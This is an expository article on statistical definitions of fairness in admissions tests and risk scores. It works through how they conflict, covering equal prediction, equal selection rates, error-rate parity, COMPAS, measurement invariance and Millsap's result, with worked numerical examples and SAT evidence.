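*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) gives an invented parole example in which equalizing the success rates of men and women predicted to succeed widens the gap in selection rates. Half of the women and a third of the men would succeed on parole. At first, an algorithm predicts success for 50% of the women and 47% of the men, but only 43% of the men with a favorable prediction succeed, compared with 60% of the women with one. The researchers then change the men's predictions so that 60% of the men with a favorable prediction succeed too. The share of men with a favorable prediction falls to 33%, so the gap between men and women grows from 3 to 17 points, the same as the gap in base rates.

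### Rates that match at one cutoff

The proof for equal prediction assumes that selection rates match at every common cutoff. An institution uses only one cutoff at a time, and the rates might happen to match at that cutoff. Suppose group B at the university had 25% high scorers, 10% middle scorers and 65% low scorers, with the usual chances of success. Its base rate would be 38%. If the university selected only high scorers, it would take 25% of each group, and 80% of those selected from each group would succeed. Equal prediction and equal selection rates would both hold, despite base rates of 50% and 38%.

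This match depends on where the cutoff is. If the university expanded and admitted middle scorers too, it would select 75% of group A and 35% of group B. If each group's scores follow a bell curve, the rates can match at only one cutoff, and only if the groups' spreads differ. For example, if the majority averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the minority averages −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, a cutoff of 1 selects 16% of each group. A cutoff of 0 selects 50% of the majority and 37% of the minority, while a cutoff of 2 selects 2.3% and 4.8%. A college whose number of places changes from year to year could therefore select one group at a higher rate one year and the other group the next, with the same test.

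Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, point out that having equal selection rates at one cutoff does not guarantee equal rates at others. They propose a stricter condition, "strong demographic parity", which requires every group to have the same distribution of scores. *Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs* (2025) adopts a relaxed version of this condition, on the grounds that exact fairness is nearly always impossible once the usefulness of decisions also counts.

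Selecting everybody or nobody also gives equal rates, but an institution that does either has no use for a test.

### Separate cutoffs

An institution can also replace the common cutoff with a separate one for each group. In Case B, cutoffs of −0.16 for the minority and 0.84 for the majority select 20% of each group, and a given score still predicts the same result in both groups. The test's developer could then truthfully claim equal prediction while the institution truthfully claims equal selection rates.

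But applicants with the same forecast no longer get the same decision. Someone who scores 0.5 has a 61% chance of success in either group but gets a place only if they belong to the minority. About 17 of the 100 minority applicants score between the two cutoffs and get in. About 145 of the 400 majority applicants score in the same range, and the institution rejects them all. When base rates differ, an institution can generally have only two of three things: scores that predict the same chance of success in every group, equal selection rates however many applicants it admits, and a single cutoff for everyone.

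Separate cutoffs and adjusted scores lead to the same decisions in Case B. Adding a point to every minority score and applying a cutoff of 0.84 to everyone selects the same people as using the original scores with cutoffs of −0.16 for the minority and 0.84 for the majority. Adjusting the scores makes the institution appear to treat equal scores alike, but a given score no longer means the same thing in both groups. Separate cutoffs make the different treatment visible, and anyone can still read the scores as forecasts.

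The institution cannot easily avoid using group membership in one of these ways. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) notes that the most useful decision rule with equal selection rates generally uses group membership both to estimate each person's chances and to set the cutoffs. Jiang and colleagues looked for the score adjustment that equalizes selection rates at every cutoff while changing the fewest decisions, on average over the cutoffs. This adjustment keeps the ranking within each group and gives all groups the same score distribution. In Case B, it adds one point to every minority score and leaves majority scores unchanged, because moving 100 applicants by a point changes fewer decisions than moving 400.

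### How large the gap must be

If prediction is equal and the chance of success rises with the score, some common cutoff produces a gap in selection rates at least as large as the gap in base rates. To see why, replace each applicant's score with the chance of success that it forecasts, a number between 0 and 1. This keeps everyone in the same order, so a cutoff on the forecasts selects the same people as some cutoff on the test. Now imagine trying every cutoff from 0 to 1. An applicant with a forecast of 0.8 clears 80% of these cutoffs, and one with a forecast of 0.2 clears 20%. A group's selection rate, averaged over all the cutoffs, is therefore its average forecast, which under equal prediction is its base rate:

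base rate = average selection rate over all cutoffs from 0 to 1

Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

gap in base rates = average gap in selection rates over all cutoffs from 0 to 1

An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so at one or more cutoffs the gap in selection rates must be at least as large as the gap in base rates. The university example shows how the average works out.

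| Minimum forecast required | Who gets in | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20% | everyone | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| above 20%, up to 50% | high and middle scorers | 75% | 30% | 45 points |
| above 50%, up to 80% | high scorers | 25% | 10% | 15 points |
| above 80% | nobody | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The second and third rows each cover 30% of the possible cutoffs, so the average gap is 0.3 × 45 + 0.3 × 15 = 18 points, which equals the difference between the base rates of 50% and 32%. At the cutoff the university uses, the gap is 15 points, slightly less than the gap in base rates. The result guarantees a large gap at some cutoff, but not at every cutoff. In the variant where the two groups have the same share of high scorers, the gap is zero when only high scorers are selected. When high and middle scorers are both selected, the gap is 40 points, so the average gap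 is 0.3 × 40 = 12 points, which equals the difference between the base rates of 50% and 38%.

When a test's forecasts are less sharp, the largest gap in selection rates has to be bigger. At the university, no forecast is below 20% or above 80%. Cutoffs outside this range select everyone or nobody, so the whole 18-point difference comes from the 60% of cutoffs in between. The gap averages 18 ÷ 0.6 = 30 points there, and must be at least that large at some cutoff. With a perfect test, it would be 18 points at every cutoff between 0% and 100%. This generalizes Thorndike's observation that groups can differ more in their scores than in later achievement.

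In the most extreme case, a test gives every member of group A a score of 50 and every member of group B a score of 32, the groups' base rates. The scores are accurate as forecasts, and equal prediction holds trivially because no score occurs in both groups. But a cutoff of 40 selects all of group A and none of group B. Equal prediction alone therefore does not show that a test distinguishes between individuals.

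In Case B, the base rates are 19 percentage points apart, but a cutoff of −0.5 for both groups selects 69% of the majority and 31% of the minority, a gap of 38 points. Stricter selection shrinks this gap, but the ratio between the two selection rates can become very large. At a cutoff of 2, the institution selects 2.3% of the majority and 0.13% of the minority. The gap is then only about 2 points, but a majority applicant is about 17 times as likely to get in.

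The largest gap in selection rates at any cutoff is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the two groups' scores. *Fairness Through Matching* (2025) lists it among several measures of unequal treatment. The average size of the gap over all cutoffs, ignoring which group is ahead, is the Wasserstein distance. Jiang and colleagues prove that it equals the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. At the university, group B's forecasts would have to rise by 18 points on average.

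Institutions might accept small departures from both rules. Matsui Smola and Smola show that the gap in base rates is at most the gap in average forecasts plus the difference between the groups' average forecast errors. If the university wanted no common cutoff to produce a gap of more than 5 points, the average forecasts could differ by at most 5 points. The other 13 points of the base-rate gap would have to come from forecast errors. For example, the scores could underpredict group A's success rate by 6.5 points and overpredict group B's by the same amount.

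## Which other definitions of fairness exclude one another?

Definitions of fairness other than equal prediction and equal selection rates also conflict. In 1971, Darlington restated these two and two others as conditions on the correlation between group and score. If group membership has a correlation of 0.2 with the criterion, the required correlation between group and score depends on the test's validity, meaning here the correlation between score and criterion across all applicants.

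| Definition | Required correlation of group with score | Validity 0.25 | Validity 0.5 | Validity 0.8 | Validity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary's rule | group-criterion correlation ÷ validity | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Thorndike's rule | group-criterion correlation | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Equal scores for equal performance | group-criterion correlation × validity | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
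| Equal selection rates | zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Equal scores for equal performance" means that people who do equally well on the criterion have the same average test score, whatever their group. At a validity of 0.5, the four definitions require correlations between group and test score of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so a test can satisfy only one of them. As validity rises, the first three requirements converge, meeting at 0.2 when the test is perfect, but equal selection rates still require a correlation of 0.

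Cleary's rule allows a less valid test to correlate more strongly with group membership, whereas a rule requiring equal scores for equal performance means the test must correlate less strongly. If a test's validity is below 0.2, Cleary's rule would require a correlation above 1, so no such test could be fair under it. Thorndike's requirement lies between the two. Darlington called it a compromise but, as Hutchinson and Mitchell report, added that psychometricians "are not in the habit of agreeing on important definitions" by compromise.

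In Cole's Case B, the minority averages half a standard deviation below the majority on the criterion, and the validity coefficient is 0.5 in each group. The four definitions require the minority's average test score to be 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 standard deviations below the majority's, respectively. The actual gap is 1 standard deviation, so the test satisfies only the first, Cleary's rule. To satisfy one of the others instead, the institution would have to add 0.5, 0.75 or 1 standard deviation to every minority score.

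These correlations describe the whole range of scores, while Thorndike's and Cole's rules apply to a single cutoff, so the two kinds of definition match only roughly. Cole noted that the equal opportunity rule satisfies Darlington's requirement for equal scores at equal performance, but this is not quite true in Case B. If the institution adds 0.75 to every minority score and fills its 100 places, it selects 30% of the capable minority applicants and 33% of the capable majority applicants. Capable majority applicants are selected more often because more of them would pass by a wide margin.

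### Three rules that can hold together

The rules of Thorndike, Cole and Linn are compatible at a single cutoff. The selection rate among the capable equals the success rate among the selected multiplied by the ratio of selection rate to base rate, so an institution that satisfies any two of these rules also satisfies the third.

Suppose a college has 100 applicants from each of two groups, with base rates of 50% and 30%. It selects 40 from the first group and 24 from the second, and three-quarters of those selected from each group succeed. The ratio of selection rate to base rate is 0.8 in both groups. The college also selects 60% of the capable applicants in each group, 30 out of 50 and 18 out of 30. All three rules hold, although the base rates differ and the test makes many mistakes.

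A single cutoff on a test with equal prediction could even produce this result. Suppose high, middle and low scorers have a 75%, 50% and 10% chance of success in either group. The first group has 40 high, 35 middle and 25 low scorers, and the second has 24, 11 and 65. A college that selects only the high scorers satisfies Cleary's rule as well as the other three. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's rules conflict unless the test is perfect or group membership is unrelated to the criterion, but his proof concerns correlations, not a single cutoff. The rules no longer all agree if the college also admits middle scorers, because it then selects 95% of the capable applicants in the first group and 78% in the second.

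The groups still differ in two error rates. In the first group, the college selects 10 of the 50 applicants who would fail, or 20%, compared with 6 of 70, or 8.6%, in the second. Of the applicants it rejects, 33% in the first group and 16% in the second would have succeeded.

### When both kinds of error must match

Thorndike's rule could just as well compare rejections with failures. *Definition and measurement of selection bias* calls the rule inconsistent because an institution that satisfies it for selection and success usually violates it for rejection and failure. In the example, the rejection rate divided by the failure rate is 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2 in the first group and 76 ÷ 70 = 1.09 in the second. When base rates differ, both versions can hold only if each group's selection rate equals its base rate. The paper proposes comparing differences instead of ratios. The size of the gap between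 selection rate and base rate is the same whether one counts selections and successes or rejections and failures.

Petersen and Novick considered requiring equal success rates among both the selected and the rejected. They also considered extending Cole's rule, which requires the same selection rate in every group among the capable, to those who would fail. The extended rule is known as *equal error rates*. They rejected this combination too, because it would require unusual circumstances. Hutchinson and Mitchell found their argument flawed because it relied on the mistaken belief that equal error rates are possible only with equal base rates.

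The table shows that both combinations are possible when the two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%. Each cell gives the figure for the group with the 50% base rate first.

| | Thorndike's, Cole's and Linn's rules | Equal error rates | Equal success among selected and among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 40% / 24% | 40% / 32% | 60% / 20% |
| Selection rate ÷ base rate | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.80 / 1.07 | 1.20 / 0.67 |
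| Selection rate among the capable | 60% / 60% | 60% / 60% | 84% / 47% |
| Selection rate among those who would fail | 20% / 8.6% | 20% / 20% | 36% / 8.6% |
| Success rate among the selected | 75% / 75% | 75% / 56% | 70% / 70% |
| Success rate among the rejected | 33% / 16% | 33% / 18% | 20% / 20% |

In the middle column, capable applicants have the same chance of being selected whichever group they belong to, and the same is true of applicants who would fail. But 44% of those selected from the second group fail, compared with 25% from the first. In the right-hand column, selected applicants from either group are equally likely to succeed, and rejected applicants from either group would be equally likely to fail. But capable applicants from the second group are little more than half as likely to be selected as those from the first.

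Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, claims that equal error rates, equal success rates and Thorndike's ratio are "mutually exclusive" when base rates differ. This is true only if the error rates and success rates are the two-sided versions. Miconi's proof starts from

selection rate ÷ base rate = selection rate among the capable + selection rate among those who would fail × (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate

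If the two selection rates on the right are the same in both groups, the ratio on the left must differ, because the last term depends on the base rate. In the middle column, the ratio is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.80 for the first group and 0.6 + 0.2 × 2.33 = 1.07 for the second. The left-hand column shows that the one-sided rules don't exclude one another, which Miconi concedes near the end of the paper.

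Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that explains why adding a fourth condition to the one-sided rules fails:

selection rate among those who would fail = selection rate among the capable × (failures ÷ successes among the selected) × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

If the first two factors on the right are the same in both groups but the base rates differ, the rate on the left must also differ. In the left-hand column, the two groups' rates are 0.6 × 1/3 × 1 = 20% and 0.6 × 1/3 × 0.43 = 8.6%.

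Chouldechova derived the equation during a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Here a high-risk rating corresponds to selection, and reoffending to success. ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend had received high-risk ratings almost twice as often as white defendants who did not. The developer, Northpointe, replied that high-risk defendants of both races reoffended at similar rates. In the data, which came from one county, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With these base rates, similar reoffending rates among high-risk defendants make unequal error rates unavoidable. Whether those error rates are unfair is a moral question that cannot be settled with the equation. Miconi adds that Thorndike's ratio also differed. There were 1.14 high-risk ratings per reoffender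 among Black defendants and 0.88 among white defendants.

Equal error rates also conflict with equal selection rates. Del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, show that under equal error rates

gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (selection rate among the capable − selection rate among those who would fail)

In the middle column, the gap is 20 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 8 percentage points. It disappears only if the college selects capable applicants at the same rate as applicants who would fail, for example by drawing lots.

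### Forecasts instead of decisions

Many tests give a graded forecast instead of a yes or no. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider scores that state each person's chance of success and set three conditions:

- Among people with a given score, the share who succeed equals that score in each group.
- People who would succeed have the same average score in each group.
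- People who would fail have the same average score in each group.

They prove that all three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *y* the average score of those who would succeed and *x* the average score of those who would fail. If the scores are accurate as forecasts, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*

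With base rates of 50% and 30%, the same *x* and *y* must satisfy both 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5 and 0.7*x* + 0.3*y* = 0.3. The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so everyone who would fail scores 0 and everyone who would succeed scores 1.

At the university with high, middle and low scorers, the forecasts are accurate but far from certain. Applicants who would earn a degree have an average forecast of 59% in group A and 44% in group B. For those who would not, the averages are 41% and 26%. Both kinds of applicant therefore get lower forecasts on average in group B, although no individual score is misleading.

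The theorem concerns average scores, and equal error rates at one cutoff are a weaker requirement. Suppose a test has four possible scores, which correctly forecast a 90%, 50%, 40% or 0% chance of success in both groups. The first group has 25, 15, 50 and 10 applicants with these scores, and the second has 5, 27, 30 and 38. If the college selects everyone with one of the two highest scores, it gets the rates in the table's middle column. Equal prediction and equal error rates both hold, even though the base rates are 50% and 30%. But the success rates among the selected are 75% and 56%, because most of those selected from the second group have the lower of the two passing scores.

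### The exceptions

When base rates are equal, it is possible to satisfy all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions. An institution could do so by giving everybody the same score, but that would be useless for selection. A useful test may still violate the conditions. For example, the average forecast for those who would succeed is 68% in the earlier group with half high and half low scorers, compared with 59% in group A, although both groups have the same base rate.

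Perfect prediction satisfies every definition discussed here except equal selection rates, if there is room for everyone who would succeed. Universities often lack that room. If the university drew lots for its 120 places among the applicants it knew would succeed, it would satisfy Thorndike's, Cole's and Linn's rules and equalize the error rates. But the success rates among the rejected would still differ, because 35% of those in group A and 20% of those in group B would have succeeded if admitted.

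Matsui Smola and Smola point out that, for decisions at a single cutoff, even an imperfect test can give both groups equal error rates and equal success rates among those selected, if nobody who gets a place fails. For example, a college could select 25 of the 50 capable applicants in one group, 15 of the 30 in the other, and no one else. It would miss half of the capable applicants in each group. This exception matters little in practice, because few institutions can choose people without any risk of failure.

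### Why a longer checklist does not settle the matter

If the groups' data differ in any way, an institution whose test satisfies a list of compatible fairness criteria still violates at least one other criterion, however long the list is. This follows from a theorem that Matsui Smola and Smola published in May 2026, which defines each criterion as a comparison of group averages, such as the average of a quantity that is 1 for applicants who score above 50 and 0 for everyone else.

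The proof represents the difference between the groups as a vector in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion measures how far the vector extends in one direction, and the institution satisfies the criterion if that distance is zero. Any finite set of criteria leaves some directions unmeasured. If the groups differ, the vector has some length, so the institution fails a criterion that measures along the vector itself, even if it satisfies every criterion in the set. Unlike the conflicts between definitions, this result holds even when base rates are equal.

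The university example showed this on a small scale, in the variant where selection rates matched at one cutoff but not at the other. With three possible scores, equal selection rates at two cutoffs are enough to establish that the groups have the same score distribution. Checking 100 cutoffs would be enough for a test marked in whole points from 0 to 100. The theorem applies to data that can take infinitely many values.

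The theorem counts any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness, so it shows less about fairness than it may seem to. Someone who accepts Cleary's rule does not think unequal score distributions make a test unfair. Matsui Smola and Smola say that whether a difference matters depends on the decision. A finite list of criteria can also cover most of the difference. In three real datasets, on incomes and reoffending, they found that between 2 and 30 well-chosen criteria accounted for about 90% of the squared length of the arrow.

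Their paper also explains what happens if the list covers every cutoff. It can then establish any one of these three properties:

- The groups have the same distribution of scores.
- They have the same distribution of scores among those who would succeed, and also among those who would fail.
- Each score means the same chance of success in both groups.

When base rates differ between groups, a useful test can have only one of these properties, unless it is perfect. A perfect test has the second and third. If a test has the first and second, its scores are unrelated to success. No test can have both the first and third.

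### How close an institution can get

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that even approximately meeting their three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. If each condition may be off by a relative 1%, their formula implies that either the base rates differ by at most 10.5 percentage points or the average score of those who would succeed is at least 0.895. With a tolerance of 5%, the permitted gap in base rates grows to about 32 points, so the theorem rules out little.

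Matsui Smola and Smola give a tighter bound. For scores that are accurate as forecasts,

gap in base rates × average forecast error ≤ largest gap in average scores

Here the forecast error is the distance between a person's score and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. The gap on the right is the difference between the two groups' average scores, either among those who would succeed or among those who would fail, whichever difference is larger. At the university, both differences are about 15 points. To reduce them to 2 points while the base rates differ by 18, the university would need a test with an average forecast error of at most 2 ÷ 18, or about 11 points. Its present test has an average error of 41 points in group A and 36 in group B.

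A similar bound applies to decisions. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the two gaps in error rates must be at least

gap in base rates × (selection rate among the capable − selection rate among those who would fail)

If the college with base rates of 50% and 30% keeps selecting 60% of the capable applicants and 20% of the others in one group, the gap in selection rates and the gap in error rates must add up to at least 8 percentage points. The college can divide this total between the two gaps, but can reduce it only by choosing less accurately in that group. If the base rates were only 5 points apart, the minimum would be 2 points.

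## Does a test that measures everyone alike also predict alike?

The definitions so far compare scores or decisions with later results. Psychometricians also call a test unbiased in a different sense, which concerns the ability behind the scores. Nobody can observe ability directly. A score depends partly on ability and partly on luck, such as a good guess or a bad night's sleep:

score = intercept + slope × ability + error

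A test has *measurement invariance* if people of equal ability have the same distribution of scores whatever their group, so two equally able applicants have the same chance of clearing any cutoff. If the errors follow a bell curve, the line relating scores to ability has the same intercept and slope in every group, and the errors have the same spread. Meredith (1993) argues in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance* that fair selection requires a strict form of this property.

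If groups differ in average ability, a test generally can't have both measurement invariance and equal prediction. In *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) suspect that many psychologists in the 1980s and 1990s thought the two were nearly the same.

### Kelley's formula

The reason lies in a formula that the statistician Truman Kelley published in 1927:

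estimated ability = reliability × score + (1 − reliability) × group average

*Reliability* is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in ability, so a test without any error has a reliability of 1. Suppose the reliability is 0.8, and two applicants score 600. One belongs to a group that averages 500 and the other to a group that averages 400. Their estimated abilities are

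0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 500 = 580

0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 400 = 560

Both estimates are below 600 because people with high scores have, on average, had some good luck. The second is lower because high ability is rarer in the second group, so luck accounts for more of its high scores. If everyone who scored 600 took an equivalent test, those from the first group would average 580 and those from the second 560. If each group's scores have a standard deviation of 100, 31% of those who score 600 in the first group have an ability of 600 or more, compared with 16% in the second.

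The test still measures equally able people alike. Members of either group whose ability is 600 score 600 on average. The difference appears only when someone infers ability from a score, as a college does when it predicts grades.

Suppose grades depend on ability in the same way in both groups. At any given score, members of the second group have less ability on average, so they earn lower grades. A college that used the first group's prediction line for everyone would overestimate the second group's ability by 20 points at every score, and so overpredict its grades. If the groups are equal in size and the college fits one line to all the students, it overestimates the second group's ability by 8 points on average and underestimates the first group's by 8.

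### Millsap's result

The psychometrician Roger Millsap proved a general version of this conflict in 1997 and returned to it in 2007. Borsboom (2006) explains in *The Attack of the Psychometricians* that when two groups differ in average ability, a test with equal prediction must have measurement bias, and a test with measurement invariance will generally have different prediction lines for the two groups.

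The result assumes that a single ability underlies both the test and the criterion, that the relations are straight lines, and that the criterion reflects ability in the same way in both groups. If the criterion rises by *k* for each point of ability, Kelley's formula gives each group's prediction line:

predicted criterion = constant + *k* × [reliability × score + (1 − reliability) × group average]

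The lines coincide only if the last term is the same in both groups. If the averages differ, this requires a reliability of 1 (a perfect test) or a *k* of 0 (a criterion unrelated to ability). Groups whose abilities differ in spread have different reliabilities, so their lines also differ in slope.

The assumption of a single ability matters because grades also depend on things such as effort and money. If the second group had an advantage in one of these equivalent to 20 points of ability, the two lines would coincide even though the test measured everyone alike. Millsap's result therefore does not settle whether a particular real test will predict alike.

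The result has an odd consequence, which Borsboom and colleagues hold against equal prediction as a definition of an unbiased test. A test developer can sometimes equalize prediction by adding questions that are harder for the lower-scoring group than for equally able people in the other group. In the example, suppose such questions take 25 points off every score in the second group and leave the reliability at 0.8. A member of this group who now scores 600 would have scored 625 before, and has an estimated ability of

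0.8 × 625 + 0.2 × 400 = 580

This matches the estimate for the first group, so the test now has equal prediction. But among people with an ability of 600, members of the first group score 600 on average and members of the second score 575. The change also lowers the second group's selection rate at a cutoff of 500 from 16% to 11%, while the first group's remains 50%.

The same reasoning applies to Cole's Case B, in which the test passes Cleary's check and the minority averages one standard deviation lower. If Millsap's assumptions hold and the test's reliability is 0.8, the gap on an invariant test would be only 0.8 standard deviations, and the remaining 0.2 would be measurement bias against the minority. In general, the share of the score gap due to bias would be one minus the reliability.

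A test can overpredict a group's results and still be biased against that group. If the unfair questions took off only 10 points instead of 25, the first group's line would still overestimate the second group's ability by 12 points. A researcher who looked only at the prediction lines would conclude that the test favored the second group. Wicherts and Millsap (2009) make the general point in their title, *The absence of underprediction does not imply the absence of measurement bias*. Different prediction lines do not prove measurement bias either. Millsap's *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998) gives two theorems on when the lines' intercepts can differ even though the test and the criterion measure everyone alike. Millsap and Meredith conclude in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias* (1992) that studies based only on observed scores and results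 cannot, in general, establish whether a test has measurement bias.

### Which group bears the errors

An invariant test also leads to different proportions of wrong decisions in the two groups. Borsboom and colleagues count applicants as capable if their ability, rather than their later performance, is above a threshold. In their example, every applicant is capable. In the lower group, 80% of applicants have an ability of 1 and 20% have an ability of 2. In the higher group, these shares are reversed. Scores equal ability plus an error with a standard deviation of 1, and the institution rejects anyone who scores below 0.

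An applicant with an ability of 1 has a 16% chance of rejection, and one with an ability of 2 has a 2% chance, whatever their group. The overall rates of wrongful rejection are

lower group: 0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 2% = 13%

higher group: 0.2 × 16% + 0.8 × 2% = 5%

This is a case of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a difference between groups appears in the total but in none of the subgroups. The capable members of the lower group are mostly close to the cutoff, where a little bad luck is enough to get them rejected.

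The proof for the general case assumes that ability follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. If everyone in a group becomes slightly more able, the institution selects more people from that group, and the number of selected people who are capable also rises. This second number grows proportionally faster because the capable people among those selected have a higher average ability than all the selected people, who also include some of lower ability. The share of selected people who are capable therefore rises with the group's average ability. The same argument with the roles of score and ability exchanged shows that the selection rate among capable people rises too.

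In the lower-ability group, the test is better at identifying people who are not capable. The table shows this for the groups that average 500 and 400, with a reliability of 0.8. An ability of 500 counts as capable, and the test cutoff is also 500.

| | Group averaging 500 | Group averaging 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants who are capable | 50% | 13% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 16% |
| Selection rate among the capable | 85% | 78% |
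| Share of the selected who are capable | 85% | 64% |
| Rejection rate among those who are not capable | 85% | 93% |
| Share of the rejected who are not capable | 85% | 96% |

The theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues imply only that the last four rates can't all match. The new proof shows that, for invariant tests with a common cutoff, every one of the four differs, and it gives the direction of each difference. If the spreads of ability also differ, some of the rates must still be unequal, but the direction varies from case to case.

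To find out how large the differences might be, Borsboom and colleagues simulated two groups of equal size whose average abilities were one standard deviation apart. They selected the top 5% or 25% of all applicants by score, counted the same percentage as capable, and varied the test's reliability from 1 to 0.7. Capable applicants in the lower-ability group were selected 5 to 10 percentage points less often than those in the other group, a gap that was fairly stable once the test contained any error. The gap between the groups in the share of selected applicants who were capable grew as reliability fell, reaching up to 20 points. The differences among rejected and incapable applicants were smaller, and serious only when the institution selected the top 25%.

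SAT scores have a reliability above 0.8 in the general population, and often above 0.9, but the size of the problem depends on their reliability among the people who apply to a particular university. Applicants choose universities that suit their scores, so those at one university tend to differ less in ability than the general population, while luck affects their scores just as much. If a test has a reliability of 0.9 in the population and the spread of ability among a university's applicants is half as wide, the reliability among those applicants is only about 0.69.

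### Extra questions near the cutoff

All these differences shrink as reliability rises. A longer test is more reliable, but testing everyone for longer is expensive, and most of the added precision goes to people far from the cutoff. Giving a longer test only to the lower-scoring group would treat the groups differently, and it would narrow the gaps among capable and selected applicants but widen those among incapable and rejected ones.

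Borsboom and colleagues instead propose giving extra questions to anyone, from any group, whose first result is close to the cutoff. These questions would be close to the difficulty that best separates people just above the cutoff from people just below it. Unlike ordinary adaptive tests, which match questions to each person's estimated ability, this method matches them to a fixed cutoff. It preserves measurement invariance and reduces wrong decisions where they are most common. A university could choose its own cutoff according to its applicants and number of places.

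Adding questions narrows the gaps in error rates but doesn't close them. The number of questions needed is still unknown and probably differs between universities. The proof also covers only a single score, while most universities use several measures, such as grades and essays. If the lower-scoring group is also behind on the other measures, the differences in errors could be larger than in the simulation. Even a perfect test would not produce equal selection rates, so adding questions can't either.

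### The case for equal prediction

Borsboom and colleagues think that psychologists should define test bias as a lack of measurement invariance. Besides the argument from unfair questions, they object that whether a test predicts equally well for two groups depends on which criterion a researcher picks and when it is measured. A test might predict first-year grades equally well for both groups but not their final degrees. They also point out that predicting test scores from grades, instead of grades from test scores, can change which group the test seems to favor. In the example with averages of 500 and 400, the invariant test overpredicts the second group's grades, which looks like bias in its favor. Yet among students with the same grades, those from the second group have lower test scores on average, which looks like bias against it.

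Michael Kane, then at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, defended equal prediction in a reply to Borsboom's 2006 article. Kane argued that when jobs or college places depend on a test, unequal prediction causes social, political and ethical problems, whether or not the test measures ability equally well in every group. Institutions have to act on scores because they can't observe ability. If an institution expects a certain performance from people with a given score and one group regularly falls short, the forecast is too high for that group, even if the test is not at fault.

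Aguinis and Smith (2007), in *Understanding the Impact of Test Validity and Bias on Selection Errors*, adopt Cleary's definition and examine what happens when an employer uses a common line for groups whose own lines differ. In the running example, with groups of equal size, the common line gives an estimated ability of 576 at a score of 600. If 576 is the minimum standard, the employer sets the cutoff at 600. The groups' own lines put the right cutoffs at 595 for the first group and 620 for the second. The employer therefore hires people from the second group with scores between 600 and 620, whose expected ability is below the standard, and rejects people from the first group with scores between 595 and 600, whose expected ability meets it. Separate cutoffs would avoid both errors, but an applicant from the lower-scoring group would then need a higher score than an equally able applicant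 from the other group. Borsboom and colleagues reject such use of group membership on ethical grounds, despite the gain in accuracy.

Lee Anna Clark, a psychologist who develops personality tests, replied to Borsboom that Millsap's point might be strictly true but make no practical difference. Whether Clark is right depends on the test's reliability. If an invariant test has a validity coefficient of 0.5 in each group and the groups' average scores are one standard deviation apart, then under Millsap's assumptions the prediction lines would differ by about 0.06 of a standard deviation on the criterion at a reliability of 0.9. Few institutions would notice that difference. At a reliability of 0.7, it would be about 0.21. Clark's reply is therefore convincing for long, reliable tests taken by a varied population, but much less so for short tests or for applicants who resemble one another.

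### Checking both properties on the SAT

To check measurement invariance, researchers usually compare several subtests that they assume reflect the same ability. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, show that researchers must compare each subtest's intercept across groups as well as its slope, which is how steeply scores rise with ability. Many have thought it enough to show that the slopes are equal, but this can miss bias. If some questions took 25 points off every score in one group, only the intercept would change.

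Few studies use the same data to check whether a test measures alike and predicts alike across groups. Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019) did so in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, using College Board records of students who enrolled at 176 colleges between 2006 and 2008. They assumed that the SAT's reading, mathematics and writing sections all reflect one general ability, and that the reading section measures it alike in every group.

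For mathematics, they rejected measurement invariance in 74.5% of their comparisons of Black and white students and 29.9% of their comparisons of Hispanic and white students. Each comparison covered one entering class at one college. Black students scored about a third of a standard deviation lower in mathematics than white students with the same estimated general ability, and Hispanic students scored about a fifth of a standard deviation lower. They found no such differences in the writing section at the same level of significance.

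Culpepper and colleagues also examined whether measurement error in the scores explains why the groups' prediction lines differ. In about a quarter of the classes where the lines had significantly different intercepts, the difference was no longer significant once the model allowed for measurement error. However, the average difference between Black and white students fell only from 0.19 to 0.17 of a grade point, and some results may have lost significance only because this model gives less precise estimates. Kelley's effect therefore seems to account for only a small part of the difference in these data.

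The finding on mathematics depends heavily on using the reading section as the basis for comparison. If Black students' schools had left them further behind in mathematics than in reading, the model would show the same pattern even if both sections measured their subjects accurately. Culpepper and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and also mention anxiety about confirming a stereotype as a possible cause.

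## Do real tests predict equally well for different groups?

Since Cleary's study of three colleges, researchers have usually found that a single equation predicts results fairly well, but not exactly, for every group. They disagree about how large the errors are and, for some groups, about whether the predictions are too high or too low.

### How researchers compare the lines

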